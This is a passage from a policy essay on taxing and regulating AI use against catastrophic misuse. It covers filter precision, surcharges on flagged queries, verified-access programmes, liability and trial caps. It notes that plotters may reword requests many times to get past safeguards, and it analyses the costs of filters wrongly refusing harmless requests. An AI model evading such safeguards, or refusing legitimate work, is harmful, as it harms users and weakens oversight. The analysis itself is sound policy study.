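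The first limit is only 8 times the average, rather than 33 times (2,000 divided by 60), because a spammer would buy machines that solve the puzzles up to four times as fast as an ordinary computer. The hourly figures are worse than the daily ones because many people switch on their computers, send a batch of messages and switch them off. Laurie and Clayton had already assumed an exemption for mailing lists, which made up about 40 per cent of legitimate email. They concluded that a puzzle on every message could not stop spam without blocking too many honest senders.

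### Spam and plots compared

The calculation gives some support to a token tax against AI-written spam. At Mark Cuban's ceiling of 50 cents per million tokens, the tax on a 200-token message would be 0.01 cents, twice what spammers charged to send a message in 2004. A spammer would pay the tax for each recipient if a model wrote each of them a personal message, but only once if the same text went to a million people.

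Hijacked computers also have a close parallel in stolen API keys, since in both cases the victim bears the charge.

A charge on email was attractive because spam depends on high volume, which a plot does not. To maintain their volume in 2004, spammers with a million hijacked machines would have needed to send 47,000 messages a day from each, nearly 800 times as many as an ordinary computer sent. Even with that gap, Laurie and Clayton could not find a limit that stopped spam without affecting honest senders.

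Someone plotting an attack may not use more AI than ordinary users do. The heaviest AI user among the novices in the virus laboratory trial used 1.4 million tokens over eight weeks, or about 25,000 a day. A programmer who runs an agent once for a million tokens uses as much as that novice did in 40 days. Any usage limit low enough to stop the novice would also stop the programmer, and sooner.

A spam message is also worth much less to the spammer than a question to an AI is to someone plotting an attack. A spammer earned 0.005 cents per message, so a charge of 0.1 cents per message was 20 times the revenue. The same charge per question would be trivial to the plotter.

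Filters were already stopping spam better than any charge on email could. In 2004 spammers sent nearly two messages for every legitimate one, and tests found that the best commercial filters let through about six spam messages for every 100 legitimate ones. That was good enough for email, because each missed message wasted only a few seconds of someone's time. A filter for dangerous AI requests would have to meet a much higher standard, because answering a single missed request could give a plotter the information they needed.

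## Operating data on targeted measures: flags, verified access and liability

Even if a filter catches nearly every dangerous exchange with an AI, almost all the exchanges it flags may be harmless. Suppose a service handles a billion exchanges, of which one in a million is dangerous, and its filter catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag 950 dangerous exchanges and about 500,000 harmless ones. These figures are assumptions, though Anthropic's newer classifiers do refuse about 0.05 per cent of real traffic.

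| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | about 500,000 | about 999.5 million | about 1 billion |

One in 527 of the exchanges the filter flags is dangerous, a precision of 0.19 per cent. A surcharge on flagged exchanges would therefore still fall almost wholly on harmless use. But it would apply to only 0.05 per cent of traffic, where the average risk is about 1,900 times that of traffic as a whole. Unflagged exchanges, which carry a twentieth of the danger, would not be charged.

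Suppose each dangerous exchange has an expected harm of $500, as in the first example of a billion-query service. A volume tax that covers the total harm would be a twentieth of a cent per exchange. A surcharge that covers the harm in flagged traffic would be 95 cents per flag. That is 1,900 times the volume tax, but still far less than the $500 of expected harm from a dangerous exchange.

The same 95 cents is the break-even cost of wrongly refusing a flagged request. Refusing all flagged requests averts $475,000 of expected harm but turns away 500,000 harmless ones, so it is worthwhile if the average wrong refusal costs the user less than 95 cents. If the expected harm of a dangerous exchange were $10,000, the break-even cost would be $19.

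Catching more of the dangerous exchanges would barely improve precision. Even if the filter caught all 1,000, only 0.20 per cent of its flags would be correct. For half to be correct, the number of false flags would have to fall by a factor of about 500.

A second check helps more. Suppose reviewers confirm 90 per cent of the true flags and clear 99 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 855 dangerous exchanges and 5,000 harmless ones, a precision of about 15 per cent, which is high enough to justify a close look at each account. The reviewers would have to read half a million exchanges, which would take about 8,350 hours at a minute each. The company would also have to keep the conversations and let someone read them.

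### Charging more for risky questions

A proposal called Risk Tokens would use flags to set prices. The provider would classify each prompt and answer, charging the usual rate for ordinary questions and much more for, say, questions about making toxins. The price would rise with each further attempt, so someone who tried hundreds of rewordings to get past a safeguard would owe hundreds or thousands of dollars instead of a few. A more ambitious version would base the price on which concepts are active inside the model as it works on an answer. When the proposal appeared, however, researchers needed hours to trace these concepts for even a short prompt.

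Unlike refusal, a surcharge still lets people with valuable questions get answers. A virologist whose question is worth $50 will pay 95 cents. But so will a plotter, who probably won't be deterred much by the price. Skilled users can also avoid the surcharge by making dangerous work look like ordinary research.

Users with the least at stake are the most likely to leave. At $5 per million tokens, an exchange of 1,000 tokens costs half a cent, so a 95-cent surcharge multiplies its price by about 190. Most students would drop a homework question at that price. If nine in ten harmless users gave up their flagged questions and none of the people planning harm did, 50,000 harmless exchanges and all 950 dangerous ones would remain. The surcharge would prevent no harm, but it would give investigators a shorter list of suspects and a record of who paid.

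Raising the charge for each repeated flag can also penalize a large legitimate customer more than a plotter. If the first flag on an account costs one cent and each later flag costs twice as much as the one before, 20 flags cost about $10,500 in total. A company that sends 40,000 harmless exchanges through one account should expect about 20 false flags and would owe that amount. A plotter who asked one flagged question from each of 20 accounts would owe 20 cents.

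If the provider keeps the surcharge, more than 99 per cent of the revenue comes from harmless queries that its filter flagged by mistake, so it loses income whenever it improves the filter. Refusing flagged queries creates the opposite incentive, because the provider loses a sale when it turns away a harmless customer. A government could remove the problem by collecting the surcharge itself, but it would then have to audit how each company's filter works.

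The proposal acknowledges that high prices could restrict some research to wealthy institutions, and suggests allowances and grants for others. Someone would have to check who the applicants are and what they do before giving these out. Once a company has done that check, it can instead give approved users access without the surcharge.

### Access for verified users

OpenAI and Anthropic already run schemes of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the reason with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to repair the software or from someone who wants to break into it. A filter based only on the wording can't distinguish the two, but knowing who is asking helps the company judge their intent.

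OpenAI began the scheme as a pilot in February 2026 and has since divided it into two levels. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval for the first level, Daybreak Blue, covers only a specific person or service using a specific model for a specific project. Daybreak Red, which gives access to specialist models, requires separate approval. Both levels supplement automated monitoring, and OpenAI still bans approved users from stealing data, deploying malware and testing systems without permission.

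Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had a single level of access until October 2026 and now has three.

| Tier | Who can apply | What the model will help with | Most users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals who regularly do security work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
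| Red Team | Organisations whose testers attack systems with permission | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | 25 | None |

The checks become stricter as the help becomes more dangerous. An individual who wants Defense Access must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A security firm that wants Red Team Access needs independent evidence of its work, such as a testing accreditation or public credit for finding a software flaw. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application together with the US government. Some uses are forbidden at every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

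The rules also address stolen API keys, which a volume tax does not. Approved organisations must replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even the lowest tier will no longer allow long-lived keys. The hackers who used one stolen key for about three weeks would have lost access within seven days under the replacement rule, unless they could still get into the victim's network and take the next key. Anthropic also requires most members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse by people it has approved.

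Biology has a similar scheme. Anthropic says its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. The company worked with the US government to develop the program's access to Mythos 5.1's advanced biology abilities.

### Why checking identities can be worth the trouble

Verification can help even if it leaves a filter's precision almost unchanged. Suppose that a tenth of the 500,000 false flags in the earlier example interrupt professionals, each of whom loses $50 of working time, and that the rest cost nothing. Refusing every flagged request would then cost professionals $2.5 million to avert $475,000 of expected harm.

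If the company verifies all those professionals and stops blocking them, but a twentieth of the plotters also pass the checks, the filter still stops about 900 dangerous exchanges and averts about $450,000 of expected harm. The cost of the checks replaces the $2.5 million cost. Precision is still only 0.2 per cent, but the people the filter still wrongly stops are those who lose least from being blocked.

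The result depends on how many plotters pass the identity check. Such checks work best against people who have no professional reason to ask dangerous questions. They are weaker against a trained scientist with bad intentions and weakest against a government. Anthropic cites the 2026 threat assessment in which the US intelligence community judges that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Scientists in such a programme could have real degrees and laboratories, and an employer to vouch for them.

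Anthropic takes some account of this in its *Cyber Verification Program*. An early October version lists reasons for rejecting an organisation, including the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities to another use or that a government could compel access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These rules may reduce the danger, but they also exclude some honest applicants because of where they work rather than anything they have done.

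Verification also does not stop someone from using an open model without safeguards. It is most useful while the most capable models are available only from companies that check their users.

### What a wrong block costs

The published figures measure the inconvenience of these schemes better than the harm they prevent. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many dangerous users its checks have stopped, or how many approved users later misused their access.

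Some people are blocked only briefly. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. Other applicants wait longer. A small testing firm without an accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work, so a new firm could be shut out for its first year. Approved users still run into some blocks on permitted work while Anthropic adjusts its filters.

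Biologists have faced a longer delay. In August 2026, Anthropic was still limiting researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus-class models, while mathematicians or historians could use the more capable Fable. The company had only begun to enrol life scientists in its access scheme. If Fable would have sped up a vaccine project by a month, losing that month is one of the harms of the filter, but counts of refusals don't include it.

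A wrong flag can also affect people who did not send the request. When suspicious activity from an organisation passes a certain threshold, OpenAI may suspend that organisation's access to the cyber models. If the organisation labels each user with a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. Without those labels, everyone in the organisation may lose access because of one employee's misunderstood experiment. The suspension lasts seven days unless the organisation appeals successfully.

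Companies can refuse fewer harmless requests by narrowing what they block. Anthropic says the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 block 60 per cent fewer harmless requests than before. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets the model search for software flaws but not write exploits for them. In the billion-exchange example, 60 per cent fewer false flags would leave 200,000, so 300,000 fewer harmless requests would be refused. Precision would rise only to 0.47 per cent, so a flag would still be weak evidence of misuse.

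### Making companies pay for the damage

Under liability, a court makes the responsible company pay for harm after it occurs, so the court doesn't have to predict which requests are dangerous. The charge applies only to that harm, however rare, and isn't spread across harmless use. Liability also gives the company a reason to find the cheapest effective safeguard, whether that is a better filter, stricter identity checks or a model with less knowledge of pathogens.

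Each plot in the worked tax example has an expected harm of $100 million. A company that expects to pay for all the damage should be willing to spend up to that amount to stop the plot. A volume tax gives the company no such incentive, because stopping the plot changes its tax bill by only the few dollars owed on the plotter's tokens.

However, a company can't pay more than it has, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. The table assumes that the company has $20 billion and that each disaster has a one in 1,000 chance.

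| Damage | Expected harm | Expected payment by the company | Share it has reason to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $20 million | 20% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $20 million | 2% |

Damage beyond $20 billion costs the company nothing, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent a disaster 50 times that size than one that would just bankrupt it. Liability therefore works best for frauds and break-ins, and worst for the catastrophes that make expected harm so concentrated. If the victims can't prove that the model's answers contributed to the attack, the company may pay nothing.

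Compulsory insurance would raise the amount available to victims. Companies would also pay regular premiums instead of a huge sum after a disaster, and insurers could charge less to companies with better safeguards. A company that could never pay $1 trillion might be able to pay $1 million a year to cover a one in a million annual chance of causing that loss. But insurers have limited funds too, and they would have to set premiums using the same uncertain forecasts that make a corrective tax hard to set.

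Charging in advance has an advantage over liability because a company may be able to pay for the expected harm even when it couldn't pay for the actual damage. A volume tax also charges in advance, but it doesn't reward the company for making the model safer.

### When developers are more optimistic than regulators

Even a solvent company may take too much risk if it believes the risk is small. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models this problem with one developer and a large population. Over two periods, the developer can try an AI system on some users, learn how harmful it is, and then release it to everyone or withdraw it. Each user benefits from the system but also adds a little harm for the whole population, including the developer.

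Without regulation, the developer counts only its own share of the harm. Suppose a million people are affected, each user gains $50, and the developer charges the full $50. The developer will sell to one more user as long as the added harm to itself is no more than $50. For that sale to benefit society as a whole, the added harm to each of the million people would have to be less than a two-hundredth of a cent.

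If developer and regulator agree about the risk, a corrective tax equal to the damage that actually occurs leads the developer to make the choices society would want, because it expects to pay for all the harm to others. But if the developer expects only a tenth of the harm that the regulator does, it also expects only a tenth of the tax, and it will release systems up to ten times as harmful as the regulator would accept. Full liability for damages has the same weakness, even if the developer can pay in full.

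The regulator could instead set the tax in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. This works in the second period. If the system is worth having, the regulator sets the tax at zero. If it isn't, the regulator sets the tax equal to the full price, which leads the developer to withdraw the system. The problem arises in the first period, when the developer chooses how many people to include in the trial. An optimistic developer overestimates the chance that the trial will lead to a profitable release, so it wants too large a trial.

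A tax could correct for that optimism only if the regulator knew how optimistic each developer was. If asked, developers would overstate their worry to lower their tax, so the regulator has to use one rate for all of them. The best rate balances the costs and benefits of testing across developers, with more weight on those who respond more to the tax. Like Diamond's single toll, this rate is a compromise that leaves almost everyone with the wrong incentive.

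Guerreiro and colleagues find that direct limits do better and achieve the best possible outcome. In the first period, the regulator caps the number of people in the trial. In the second, it looks at the results and either approves the system or orders the developer to withdraw it. The cap works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes, because in the model every developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator and so wants a trial at least as large as the cap allows.

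The cap and the approval decision also avoid the judgment-proof problem, in which a developer can't pay for all the damage it causes, because neither depends on anyone's ability to pay. When Guerreiro and colleagues assume that no tax can exceed the developer's sales revenue, taxes on actual damage fail in both periods, even if everyone agrees about the risk. Taxes set in advance still lead to the right decision on full release but make the trial too large.

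This approach has precedents. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up a "regulatory sandbox" in 2015, in which firms try new financial products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the idea. American and German authorities have also run pilot programmes for self-driving vehicles.

The model's result against taxes applies only to taxes that charge the same amount for every licence. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax with a sudden jump, which confiscates the developer's revenue if the developer exceeds the cap, would work just as well, although such a tax is in effect a cap. The model also measures success by the regulator's beliefs, so if the developer is right about the risk and the regulator is wrong, the approval system will hold back something useful.

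For concentrated misuse, a bigger limitation is that every user in the model adds the same amount of harm. The regulator chooses how many people may use the system but not which ones, so the model doesn't compare ways of separating plotters from everyone else. A trial may also fail to reveal a rare danger. If there are 100 plotters among 500 million users, a random trial with a million people has only an 18 per cent chance of including any of them.

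Guerreiro and colleagues count red-teaming as a form of trial, and it is probably the more useful form for assessing the risk of catastrophic misuse. Experts can test whether a model gives dangerous help without waiting for a real plotter to ask. A regulator could learn from the results whether the model needs strong safeguards before release, though not which users are dangerous.

### The case for a simple tax that pays for safeguards

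All these measures are hard to run, because someone has to read conversations, check identities, prove what caused a disaster or judge test results. A volume tax needs only the token count that companies already keep for billing, so it can be collected without intruding on users' privacy, and it can't wrongly deny anyone access.

Faivre and Cen (2026) make a broader practical case for AI taxes in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. Companies already know how to file tax returns and governments already know how to audit them, while the methods and staff for auditing AI systems are still developing. A small firm can ask its accountant for help instead of hiring a specialist in AI regulation. In the United States, Congress can also pass tax measures by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, whereas most other laws can need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. A tax may therefore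 do more good than a better safeguard that never becomes law.

Faivre and Cen warn that taxing a stand-in for harm, such as tokens, can misprice harms that vary with context. A tax on tokens or API calls would also miss the training of new models and could encourage large firms to build their own systems to avoid it. They argue that charging close to the user makes most sense when harm grows with use and users respond to price and have less harmful alternatives. Catastrophic misuse fits these conditions poorly. For irreversible harms, such as those from powerful models without safeguards, Faivre and Cen would put the charge closer to the developer.

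Their strongest argument for safety is that the money could help enforce AI laws. Enforcement requires investigators, testing tools and technical staff, and governments struggle to pay enough to compete with AI companies for staff. The 2026 US budget gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, at least $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. For 2027, NIST has asked for $73 million.

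A tax of about 0.7 cents per million tokens would cover that, raising $73 million if it applied to all 10 quadrillion tokens in the worked tax example. At the average business price of 68 cents per million tokens, it would add only about 1 per cent to the bill. With a price response of 1, the cost in lost harmless use would be about $400,000 a year.

Such a tax would be meant to raise revenue, and would do almost nothing to deter a plotter. In the worked example, each plot carries $100 million of expected harm, so spending $73 million a year would pay for itself if it stopped three plots every four years. If plotters respond a tenth as strongly as other users, the best volume tax in that example gains only $10 million a year through its effect on prices. Using the revenue to stop one plot a year would bring a net gain of about $27 million a year. Nobody knows how many plots $73 million would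 stop, but how a government spends the revenue could matter more than the tax's effect on prices.

The argument works only if the money reaches the safeguards. Faivre and Cen point out that governments can spend tax revenue on anything unless the law reserves it for a purpose. As a precedent, they cite the fees American tobacco companies pay to help fund the agency that regulates them. A government could also pay for AI oversight out of income tax. The case for a token tax is that the industry creating the need for oversight would pay for it, and that the funding might be steadier than an annual budget.

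A government could also use the tax to reward good safeguards. Faivre and Cen suggest credits for companies that meet safety benchmarks. At Mark Cuban's ceiling, a company that sold a quadrillion tokens a year would owe $500 million, so a 10% credit would save it $50 million. That would give the company a reason to improve its filters and identity checks, which a plain volume tax does not. But the benchmark would have to measure whether the safeguards stop dangerous users. If the credit depended on a low rate of refusals or a high number of flags, a company could earn it by moving its filter's threshold.
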